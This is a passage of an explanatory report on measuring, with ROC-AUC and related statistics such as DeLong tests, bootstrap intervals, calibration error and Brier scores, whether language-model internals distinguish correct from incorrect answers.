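# Using ROC-AUC to assess whether a language model's internals separate correct from incorrect answers

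## What it means to ask whether a model's internals reveal a wrong answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives an example from the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Given the opening words "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 called Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, though it is one of the two largest. The text is the end product of a long computation, and a researcher who can read that computation can ask whether anything in it differs between wrong answers and right ones.

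The usual way to answer this question is to reduce some internal quantity to one number per answer and compute the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC, which many papers write AUROC). ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher number than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

There is some reason to expect a model's internals to differ between correct and incorrect answers. A model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each one constrains what can follow. "Smallest" is a plausible word after "Pluto is the", since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but once the model has written it, few true endings remain. Azaria and Mitchell also imagine a sentence that begins "Tiztoutine has a population of" (Tiztoutine is a town in Morocco). It has to end in a number, even if the model's training data never contained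 that number. So a model can write a falsehood because the earlier words leave few true endings or require a fact it never learned, and its internals may still carry some trace of this.

### What a model computes before it answers

A model turns each word fragment of its input, called a token, into a long list of numbers, called a vector. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in much of this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, or about 131,000 numbers per token. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) uses "final hidden state" to mean the vector of the last input token at the last layer. Researchers often examine this vector because the model has processed the whole input by that point.

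Each layer has two main operations. The first, attention, computes a weight for each token up to and including the current one, and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own set of attention weights. A feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

After the last layer the model converts the newest hidden state into one raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

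$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The program picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the sequence probability. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ it is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

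Some models have mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small network called the router picks a few of many feedforward networks (the experts) for each token and combines their outputs. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per token and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32, according to *RouterInterp* (2026), an analysis of how such routers specialise. Models without experts are called "dense".

### The measurement as a chain of four parts

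Studies of this kind collect a model's answers, mark each one correct or incorrect, give each a score, and measure how well the scores separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones. For example, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, ran five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on seven question datasets, with greedy decoding. On the short-answer datasets, another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each answer was right. The researchers extracted 19 sets of features from the models' computations and trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness, on each set. They used the probe's output as the score and ROC-AUC as their main measure of separation.

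Each part of the chain, including how the answers are collected, can change the meaning of the final number. Duan and colleagues gave Llama 2 models the question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?", once with the answer "Nothing happens" and once with "You grow watermelons in your stomach", and compared the final hidden states. Over the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a dataset that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, the correct answer moved the final hidden state further from its position at the end of the question than the incorrect answer did. The models wrote neither answer, so this is a difference between reading a true answer and reading a false one. Applying the result to the Pluto case, where the model produced the error itself, requires a further inference.

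Azaria and Mitchell first trained and tested a classifier on 6,084 ready-made statements about cities, animals, chemical elements and similar topics. They then had OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, write its own statements, and kept 245 of them. The classifier did best on the ready-made statements when it used hidden states from layer 20, with an average accuracy of 71%. Using the same layer, it averaged 60% on the model's own statements.

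Marking statements as true or false can be hard even for people. Three human judges labelled the 245 statements after searching the web, and they agreed on nearly all of them. All three marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. Under that label, a score that indicates the sentence is plausible counts as an error, although the label itself may be wrong.

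Researchers moved from plain accuracy to measuring separation because accuracy depends on a cut-off, above which every answer counts as "predicted correct". With hidden states from layer 28 and a cut-off of 0.5, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier correctly labelled 64% of the statements OPT generated, but it called far too many of them true. When the researchers used 30% of the statements to choose a better cut-off, near 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The classifier's ROC-AUC of 0.76 doesn't depend on a cut-off, because it uses only the order of the scores.

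### Three things that papers call "internal"

Papers use the word "internal" for different quantities. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) counts both token probabilities and hidden-layer activations as internal signals. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses "internal-state methods" only for methods that need attention weights or hidden representations, and separately lists those that use only token probabilities. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) adds the router's behaviour. The claim that "internal signals predict errors" can therefore mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

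Output probabilities are the least internal of these. The model has to compute them anyway to choose a token, and they describe the text directly: how likely this wording was, given the prompt. That is also their weakness as a guide to truth, since a probability responds to sentence length and to how common the words are. In a small set of examples from Azaria and Mitchell, OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a sequence probability almost 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates". Their hidden-state classifier, reading the same model, put the chance of truth at 3% for the flat Earth and 62% for the round one. (A handful of examples shows that the two signals can come apart. It cannot show how often.)

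Hidden states and attention weights come earlier in the model's computation than the output probabilities. They are far larger and contain much information unrelated to correctness, so researchers usually need a probe or a summary formula to get a score from them.

Expert routing exists only in mixture-of-experts models. Fonseca and colleagues measure, among other things, how evenly the router's scores are spread across the experts and how much the chosen experts' outputs differ. They reason that when no expert scores clearly higher than the rest, the model may have little knowledge relevant to the token it is processing.

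Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, can run the model and record all of these signals. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of some models, so any laboratory with suitable hardware can do this. Most people use commercial models through an API, an interface that takes in a prompt and sends back text. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls access "white-box" when the internals are open, "black-box" when only text comes back, and "gray-box" in between, for instance when the interface also returns token probabilities.

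Gray-box access can change from one model to the next. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Google's Gemini API on its Vertex AI platform would return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) for the chosen token and its top alternatives. A later post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, describes one user's test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has listed log-probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, and a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an API error message to the same effect.

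Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many mainstream models are available only through interfaces that do not expose hidden states. Outside researchers therefore study hidden states and routing in models with public weights, which are often fairly small. Only the companies that hold the weights of the large closed models can check whether the results carry over to those models.

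### Early work, 2022 and 2023

In the influential paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested two ways of getting a model to predict its own correctness, using models of up to 52 billion parameters.

In the simpler one, they showed the model a question and an answer it had written earlier, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true", which they called P(True). This is the output probability of a verdict on the answer, not of the answer itself. Performance on short answers improved when the prompt also showed several other answers the model had sampled for the same question.

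The other quantity, P(IK), for "I know", is estimated before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question to see how often the model got it right. They then attached a small extra output to the model and trained it to predict that success rate from the question alone. On new questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, its ROC-AUC was 0.864. Trained only on trivia, the predictor reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion task. When the training data included LAMBADA and other tasks, the LAMBADA figure rose to 0.853. Later trained predictors have also had problems with new kinds of data.

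The 0.864 measures how well questions the model usually gets right are separated from questions it usually gets wrong, so it doesn't measure how well good and bad answers to the same question can be told apart. Training adjusted the entire model along with the extra output, so the result shows that a model can learn to predict its own successes, but not how much of the information was already there in a readable form before training.

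Azaria and Mitchell did not modify the model, so their experiment is a cleaner test of what the hidden states contain. They recorded hidden states while a model read true and false statements, and trained a small neural network to tell the two apart. They always tested the network on a topic missing from its training data, so that it could not succeed by memorising facts about cities or animals. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy because they come from the best of five layers in each model. Asking OPT whether a statement was true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave about 54% accuracy.

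The paper's title goes well beyond this, because lying requires an intention to deceive and the experiment didn't test for one. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found evidence against even the narrower claim that the classifier had found a general representation of truth. They showed that the classifier, which was trained only on affirmative statements, fails on negated ones, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts. Researchers still use the method but choose the layer more carefully. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model behaviour, tries every layer and keeps the one with the highest ROC-AUC on data set aside for choosing the layer.

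### What a good score would be useful for

The most direct use is to flag errors. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a system could mark a low-scoring statement as doubtful, or delete it and write another. Fonseca and colleagues score every token, so that a reader could see which part of a long answer to distrust. A system could also decline to answer when the score falls below some cut-off. Kadavath and colleagues had the longer-term goal of training honest AI systems, and they regarded a system's ability to recognise what it does and does not know as a prerequisite.

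Whether a model's internals reveal a wrong answer is also a scientific question about what the model represents. Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text well. After the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is that people used to believe this. After "The Earth orbits the sun", the text is more likely to move on to other planets. To predict these continuations, the model should have something in its hidden states that distinguishes the two sentences.

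These purposes call for different evidence. Someone who wants to flag errors doesn't need to know why a score works. A score that only tracks question difficulty will still produce useful flags if the model tends to fail on hard questions. But that explanation would almost defeat a claim about what the model represents about its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern in a footnote, noting that P(IK) might be learning how hard a question is in general. As a partial check, they compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

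Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a separate model to judge the responses of seven language models without access to their probabilities, weights or hidden states. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.862 on new responses from the same seven models. Kadavath and colleagues' 0.864 came from different data, so the near-match is a coincidence. A judge can evidently do well without seeing the internals, so a high ROC-AUC for a hidden-state score means little until someone has compared it, on the same answers, with that of a score computed from outside information alone.

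## How ROC-AUC is computed and read

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a score performs at every possible cut-off. Radar engineers devised it during the Second World War to study the detection of enemy objects, and medical researchers later adopted it for diagnostic tests. Much of the statistical theory that language-model researchers use with it comes from medicine, where the two classes are sick and healthy patients rather than correct and incorrect answers.

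### From cut-offs to a curve

Suppose a model answers eight questions, five correctly and three incorrectly. Some method gives the correct answers scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and the incorrect ones 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30. Anyone who wants to act on these scores has to pick a threshold $\tau$ and accept the answers that score at or above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that pass, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that pass. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) writes them out for language-model predictions in a form equivalent to this:

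$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{correct answers scoring at least } \tau}{\text{all correct answers}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{incorrect answers scoring at least } \tau}{\text{all incorrect answers}}$$

With a threshold above 0.95 nothing passes and both rates are 0. Lowering the threshold lets the answers in one at a time:

| Threshold | Answer that now passes | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
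| 0.95 | correct | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | correct | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | incorrect | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | correct | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | correct | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | incorrect | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | correct | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | incorrect | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ROC curve plots TPR (vertical) against FPR (horizontal). Each correct answer moves it up by a fifth and each incorrect answer moves it right by a third, so the area underneath consists of three strips, each a third wide, with heights 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0:

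$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.4 + 0.8 + 1.0) = 0.733$$

If a score perfectly separates correct from incorrect answers, the curve rises straight to the top left corner before moving right, and the area under it is 1. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the curve stays near the diagonal and the area is about 0.5.

### The same number as a count of pairs

Each strip corresponds to one incorrect answer, and its height is the share of correct answers that score above it. Averaging the heights gives the share of all correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. There are 5 × 3 = 15 pairs here, and four are in the wrong order. The correct answers at 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 score below the incorrect answer at 0.85, and the correct answer at 0.40 also scores below the incorrect one at 0.50. The other 11 pairs are in the right order, which again gives 11/15, or 0.733.

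Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. They stressed that it requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. With $s_i$ for the score of correct answer $i$, $t_j$ for the score of incorrect answer $j$, and $n_c$ and $n_w$ for the numbers of correct and incorrect answers,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_c\, n_w} \sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \sum_{j=1}^{n_w} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j] \right)$$

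where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The double sum is the Mann–Whitney $U$ statistic, which statisticians had used for decades to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. Nobody has to go through the pairs to compute it. Rank all the answers from the lowest score (1) to the highest, add up the ranks of the correct ones to get $R_c$, and then

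$$U = R_c - \frac{n_c(n_c+1)}{2}.$$

In the example, the correct answers have ranks 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 26, so $U$ is 26 − 15 = 11. The Mann–Whitney test gives the probability that a score unrelated to correctness would produce a $U$ at least this high. Five correct and three incorrect answers can be ordered in 56 ways, and 11 of those give a $U$ of 11 or more. A random score would therefore reach a ROC-AUC of at least 0.733 on these eight answers about one time in five, so the result is little evidence that the method works.

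The pairwise definition is also the easiest way to read a published figure. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.83 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for a probe that uses the hidden state at the end of a model's answer. This means that the right answer has the higher score in about 83% of the right–wrong pairs from that test. The figure is not the probe's accuracy, which can be calculated only after someone sets a threshold for classifying answers as right or wrong.

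Papers differ in whether a high score marks a correct or an incorrect answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) scores uncertainty, so it defines ROC-AUC as the probability that a correct answer gets a *lower* score than an incorrect one. Papers on hallucination detection often treat errors as the positive class and give them high scores. These conventions all produce the same area, because reversing both the scores and the classes doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly. Reversing only one of them changes an area of $A$ to $1 - A$.

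Since only the order of the scores matters, squaring every score in the example doesn't change the ROC-AUC. The correct answers now have 0.9025, 0.81, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, the incorrect ones have 0.7225, 0.25 and 0.09, and the same 11 pairs are in the right order. Any other transformation that keeps the scores in order, such as taking the logarithm of a sequence probability, also leaves the ROC-AUC unchanged. Dividing that logarithm by the length of the answer can change it, because a different answer in a pair may then score higher. ROC-AUC therefore doesn't measure calibration. Scoring an answer 0.95 or 0.9025 gives the same ROC-AUC here, though at most one of those numbers can be the true chance that the answer is right.

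The transformation must be the same for every answer, and researchers can break this condition without noticing. A common design splits the data into five folds, trains a detector on four of them, scores the fifth, and repeats until every answer has a score. Researchers can then average the five areas, or pool all the scores and compute a single area. Pooling also compares scores from differently trained detectors, whose scales may not match. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, this choice changed which method ranked first on a long-text dataset. Gated Hybrid had the highest average over the folds, 0.731, but its pooled area was 0.688, below another method's 0.728. The dataset had only 30 queries. With one answer per query, each fold would hold six answers and at most nine pairs, so a single pair could change a fold's area by 0.11 or more.

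### Ties on a coarse scale

When asked for their confidence, language models tend to give the same few numbers. Suppose the method in the example reported 90 for every score of 0.50 or higher and 80 for every lower score. The five correct answers would get 90, 90, 90, 90 and 80, and the three incorrect ones would get 90, 90 and 80.

After rounding, the correct answer scores higher in only four of the 15 pairs, those that match a correct 90 with the incorrect 80. Two pairs are in the wrong order, because the correct 80 scores below both incorrect 90s, and the other nine are ties. Counting each tie as half a point gives a total of 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 and an area of 8.5/15 = 0.567. The underlying signal is unchanged, so the drop from 0.733 comes entirely from the rounding, which turned seven correctly ordered pairs and two wrongly ordered pairs into ties.

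Giving each tie half a point is equivalent, on average, to breaking it with a coin toss. It also matches the area under the curve, because tied answers pass the threshold together and the curve follows a sloping line rather than steps, which gives half credit. Other conventions can change the result greatly. The coarse score would get 4/15, or 0.267, if ties counted as failures, and 13/15, or 0.867, if they counted as successes. Published definitions often don't specify how to treat ties. Santilli and colleagues' formula, for example, has a strict inequality and no term for ties, which is fine for continuous scores but would lower the AUC of coarse ones if implemented literally.

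With only two possible scores, there is a single useful threshold, and the area reduces to $(1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR})/2$. For the example, this is (1 + 0.8 − 0.667)/2, again 0.567. Some stated confidences come close to having only two values. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which compares probes with what models say about their own errors, uses the term "collapse" for reported confidence that bunches at the two ends of the scale. ROC-AUC alone can't show whether a low value for such a score means that the model has little information about which answers are wrong, or that it has the information but the reported confidence doesn't reflect it.

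Probes can also produce tied scores. Alkiek and colleagues calibrated theirs with isotonic regression, which fits a step function to the scores and gives every answer on the same step the same probability. This never reverses the order of two answers, but it ties some whose scores originally differed, and they note that their calibrated probabilities take few different values. A researcher who wants to assess the probe's full ranking should compute ROC-AUC before calibration.

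### Values below 0.5

ROC-AUC ranges from 0 to 1, although *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* gives the range as 0.5 to 1. An area below 0.5 means the score does worse than chance. At 0.3, for example, the incorrect answer has the higher score in 70% of pairs. The ranking is still informative but reversed, so subtracting every score from 1 would yield an area of 0.7.

Real inversions seem to occur. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) tested whether models become more confident in wrong answers when they have part of the evidence they need. On 160 questions that require three linked facts, the incorrect answer had higher confidence in about 70% of correct-incorrect pairs. The paper reports an AUC of 0.702 because it counts wrong answers as the positive class; counting correct answers as positive, as this report does, would give 0.298. The result was well outside the range that chance produced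 in a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times. The AUC on control datasets was near 0.5.

Many values below 0.5 are noise, though. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 1B model had a ROC-AUC of 0.483. The study classes the model as indeterminate and recommends treating it as an unknown. This caution is sound because the deviation of 0.017 from 0.5 is smaller than the sampling error in most studies of this kind.

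Researchers who flip a score's direction after seeing its test result have to disclose it, because flipping can inflate the ROC-AUC. On a test set of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, a useless score will have an ROC-AUC below 0.5 about half the time. A researcher who flips it whenever that happens will report about 0.55 on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by fixing the direction in advance, from theory or from separate data.

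*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, reversed the scores of three of its six methods after finding that they were slightly higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones, on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. It used the reversed scores in every later result and reported the inversion as a finding. The paper suggests that one method's scores were inverted because small models may repeat the same popular misconception when they are wrong and vary their wording when they are right. It describes the other two methods' scores as nearly uniform, with little separation in either direction, so reversing them may mostly have moved noise from below an AUC of 0.5 to above it.

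### How precise a single ROC-AUC is

A different sample of questions would have given a different area, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for it. For an area $A$,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_c - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_w - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_c\, n_w}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random correct answers both score above one random incorrect answer, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random correct answer scores above two random incorrect ones. These terms are necessary because the pairs aren't independent: one badly scored answer spoils every pair it belongs to. Hanley and McNeil estimate both from the area alone:

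$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Suppose a model gets 676 questions right and 59 wrong, and a score has an area of 0.75. Then $Q_1$ is 0.600, $Q_2$ is 0.643 and the standard error is about 0.0275. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.70 to 0.80. The interval is wide for a test with 735 questions and nearly 40,000 pairs because there are only 59 wrong answers. Doubling the number of correct answers would reduce the standard error only to 0.026, while doubling the number of incorrect ones would reduce it to 0.021. If the same 735 answers were split evenly, it would be 0.018. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes on a given dataset, so it gets harder to measure how well a score detects those mistakes.

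The shortcuts for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume that scores are more spread out in the positive class than in the negative class, so the standard error can depend on which class is called positive. This matters when the classes are so unequal. Treating the 59 errors as the positive class gives a standard error of 0.038 instead of 0.0275 for the same data. Estimating $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ directly from the scores, which Hanley and McNeil also show how to do, avoids the problem.

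Most recent studies use the bootstrap instead. A program draws answers from the test set at random, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, so some answers can appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the area for the new set, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports such an interval for a probe on a Mistral model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The probe had an area of 1.00 on its training data and 0.57 on the test data, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.79. With an interval this wide, the probe could be useful, no better than chance, or inverted, scoring incorrect answers above correct ones more often than not.

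A rare class can also be missing from some bootstrap resamples, which leaves the area undefined because there are no pairs to compare. If a large test set contains three incorrect answers, about 5% of the resamples will contain none of them. Papers handle this in several ways, none of which adds information about the rare class. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards such resamples. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports an area only if each class has at least ten responses, and for its most unbalanced data it resamples the two classes separately, which guarantees that both are present.

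### Comparing two methods on the same answers

In most papers, researchers want to know whether one score is better than another. Hanley and McNeil calculated that each method needs 176 cases of each class to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between areas of 0.825 and 0.90 in a one-sided test at the 5% level. This assumes separate cases for each method. When both methods score the same answers, an unrepresentative sample affects both areas, and much of its effect cancels out in the difference.

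DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced the standard test for this situation. For each correct answer, compute $V$, the share of incorrect answers that score below it. For each incorrect answer, compute $W$, the share of correct answers that score above it. Ties count half in both. The average of the $V$ values is the area, and so is the average of the $W$ values. With methods $a$ and $b$, take the difference in $V$ and in $W$ answer by answer, and let $S^2$ stand for the sample variance of those differences:

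$$\text{Var}(A_a - A_b) \approx \frac{S^2(V^a - V^b)}{n_c} + \frac{S^2(W^a - W^b)}{n_w}, \qquad z = \frac{A_a - A_b}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(A_a - A_b)}}$$

If the methods were equally good, $z$ would roughly follow a standard normal distribution, which gives the p-value.

We can apply the formula to the fine and coarse scores from the worked example. Their areas differ by 0.167, with a standard error of 0.141, so $z$ is 1.18 and the p-value is about 0.24. Eight answers are far too few for the approximation, so this only illustrates the steps. Treating the two areas as independent would have given a standard error of 0.291, about twice as large.

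Hayes and colleagues used DeLong's test to compare their judge with the baselines that scored all 1,953 test answers. The best of these baselines had a ROC-AUC of 0.649, and every p-value was below 0.001. Hayes and colleagues excluded two other baselines from the test because these had scored only 1,376 of the answers.

The paired bootstrap serves the same purpose with fewer formulas. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) sets out the steps: draw a resample, score every method on it, record the difference, and repeat. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, that is evidence that one method scores higher. The paired bootstrap also works for other metrics, and it can be used when the methods rate different answers to the same questions. This was necessary in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), because each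 confidence method had its own predicted answers and therefore its own correctness labels.

Checking whether two methods' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for computing an interval on their paired difference. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four hallucination detectors on 200 trivia answers from each of two small models. On the Llama model, a simple word-overlap baseline scored 0.836 and the next-best method 0.723, but the study treats them as tied because their intervals overlap. Each interval includes variation that the methods share, so two intervals can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly above zero. The overlap in this study therefore establishes neither a winner nor a tie.

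Testing many pairs of methods can produce false positives, since at the 5% level about one in twenty comparisons between equally good methods will look significant. The study of tabular questions applied a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance as the number of tests grows. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* made no correction across its models and datasets and calls its intervals exploratory.

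For trained probes, the usual interval also leaves out the variation that comes from training. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of internal signals for checking a model's reasoning, trains its probes once, freezes their scores and resamples only the test items, so its intervals describe those particular probes. The study separately reports that retraining from different random starting points also changed the ROC-AUC values, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.014. A difference in ROC-AUC of 0.01 could therefore be real for two particular probes and still disappear after retraining.

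### Several answers to one question

All of these methods assume that the test items are independent. Many studies sample several answers to each question, and those answers tend to be right or wrong together and to get similar scores. A bootstrap that resamples individual answers treats ten answers to the same question as ten independent pieces of evidence, so its confidence interval is too narrow. Resampling whole questions, each with all its answers, fixes this. The standard DeLong test needs a similar adjustment.

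*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) follows this rule with medical facts that each appear in a correct and an incorrect version. Each resample includes both versions of a fact or neither.

Statisticians have a rough measure of how much this matters, the design effect, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to comparisons of language models:

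$$DE = 1 + (m - 1) \times ICC$$

Here $m$ is the average number of items per group, and $ICC$, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the items in a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For example, with 1,000 answers, ten to each of 100 questions, and an $ICC$ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the answers carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. The formula is exact only for simple averages and gives only a rough estimate for ROC-AUC.

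Groups can also be larger than a question. *Resolution Diagnostics* compared the accuracy of ten leading models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and grouped the questions into their 14 subjects. In nearly every resample, five or six of the nine comparisons between neighbouring models remained unresolved. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) resamples the 53 "runners" in its data first, then the cases within each runner. Some dependence remains because different runners share some of the same cases.

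Resampling by question corrects the confidence interval but doesn't change which pairs of answers ROC-AUC compares. Most pairs still contain a correct answer to one question and an incorrect answer to another, so a score can get a high ROC-AUC by tracking how easy the questions are. A within-question ROC-AUC avoids this by comparing only answers to the same question.

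## What ROC-AUC leaves out: calibration, rejection and thresholds

ROC-AUC uses only the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when the scores are useless as probabilities. Suppose a method gives every correct answer a score of 0.02 and every incorrect answer 0.01. Its ROC-AUC is 1, but anyone who read the scores as probabilities of correctness would reject every answer.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

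Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from being true probabilities. It sorts the answers into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers there. With $N$ answers in total and $n_b$ in bin $b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{average score}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\right|$$

In the previous section's example, the five correct answers have scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and the three incorrect ones have scores of 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30. If scores of 0.50 or more go in one bin and the rest in another, the upper bin has an average score of 0.767 and an accuracy of 0.667, and the lower bin has an average score of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.5. The ECE is then (6 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.15)/8, or about 0.11. The ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. A single bin for all eight answers gives 0.04, and a separate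 bin for each answer gives 0.375.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the eight answers get 0.204. Squaring their scores leaves the ROC-AUC at 0.733 but raises the Brier score to 0.235. Giving every answer a score of 0.625, the overall accuracy, would result in a Brier score of 0.234. So the squared scores, read as probabilities, are slightly worse than a constant that contains no information about individual answers.

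ECE can be perfect even when confidence doesn't separate correct from incorrect answers. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy has an ECE of 0 and a ROC-AUC of 0.5. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a real model whose confidence was nearly constant, though far above its accuracy. MedGemma-27b-it, a version of Google's Gemma-3-27b-it tuned on biomedical data, had to name the tissue type in microscope images of colorectal tissue and state its confidence from 0 to 100. It gave a confidence of 95 to 96% of the images, but was right on only 40.6% of them. Its ECE was 0.553 and its ROC-AUC was 0.499.

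The researchers then applied Platt scaling, which uses separate data to fit an S-shaped curve that maps scores to probabilities. MedGemma's ECE fell to a very low 0.010, but its Brier score was 0.240, the same as for assigning the overall accuracy to every image. Gemma-3's stated confidence contained some information. After recalibration with isotonic regression, its Brier score was 0.200, compared with 0.230 for a constant prediction.

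Another problem with ECE is that it assumes a single numerical confidence for a prediction from a fixed set of classes, which is hard to define for open-ended text (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Many internal scores, such as an average log-probability, also aren't probabilities of being correct. The same paper considers ROC-AUC less useful for deployment than calibration, but that depends on the deployment. A system that sends the lowest-scoring tenth of its answers to a human reviewer only needs scores that rank the answers well.

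### When errors are rare

ROC-AUC also ignores how common errors are, because the true and false positive rates are shares within each class. Consider a detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 400 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so 80% of its flags are justified. This share is the detector's precision. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, and its precision is about 17%. Both cases correspond to the same point on the ROC curve. For a share $\pi$ of wrong answers,

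$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi)}$$

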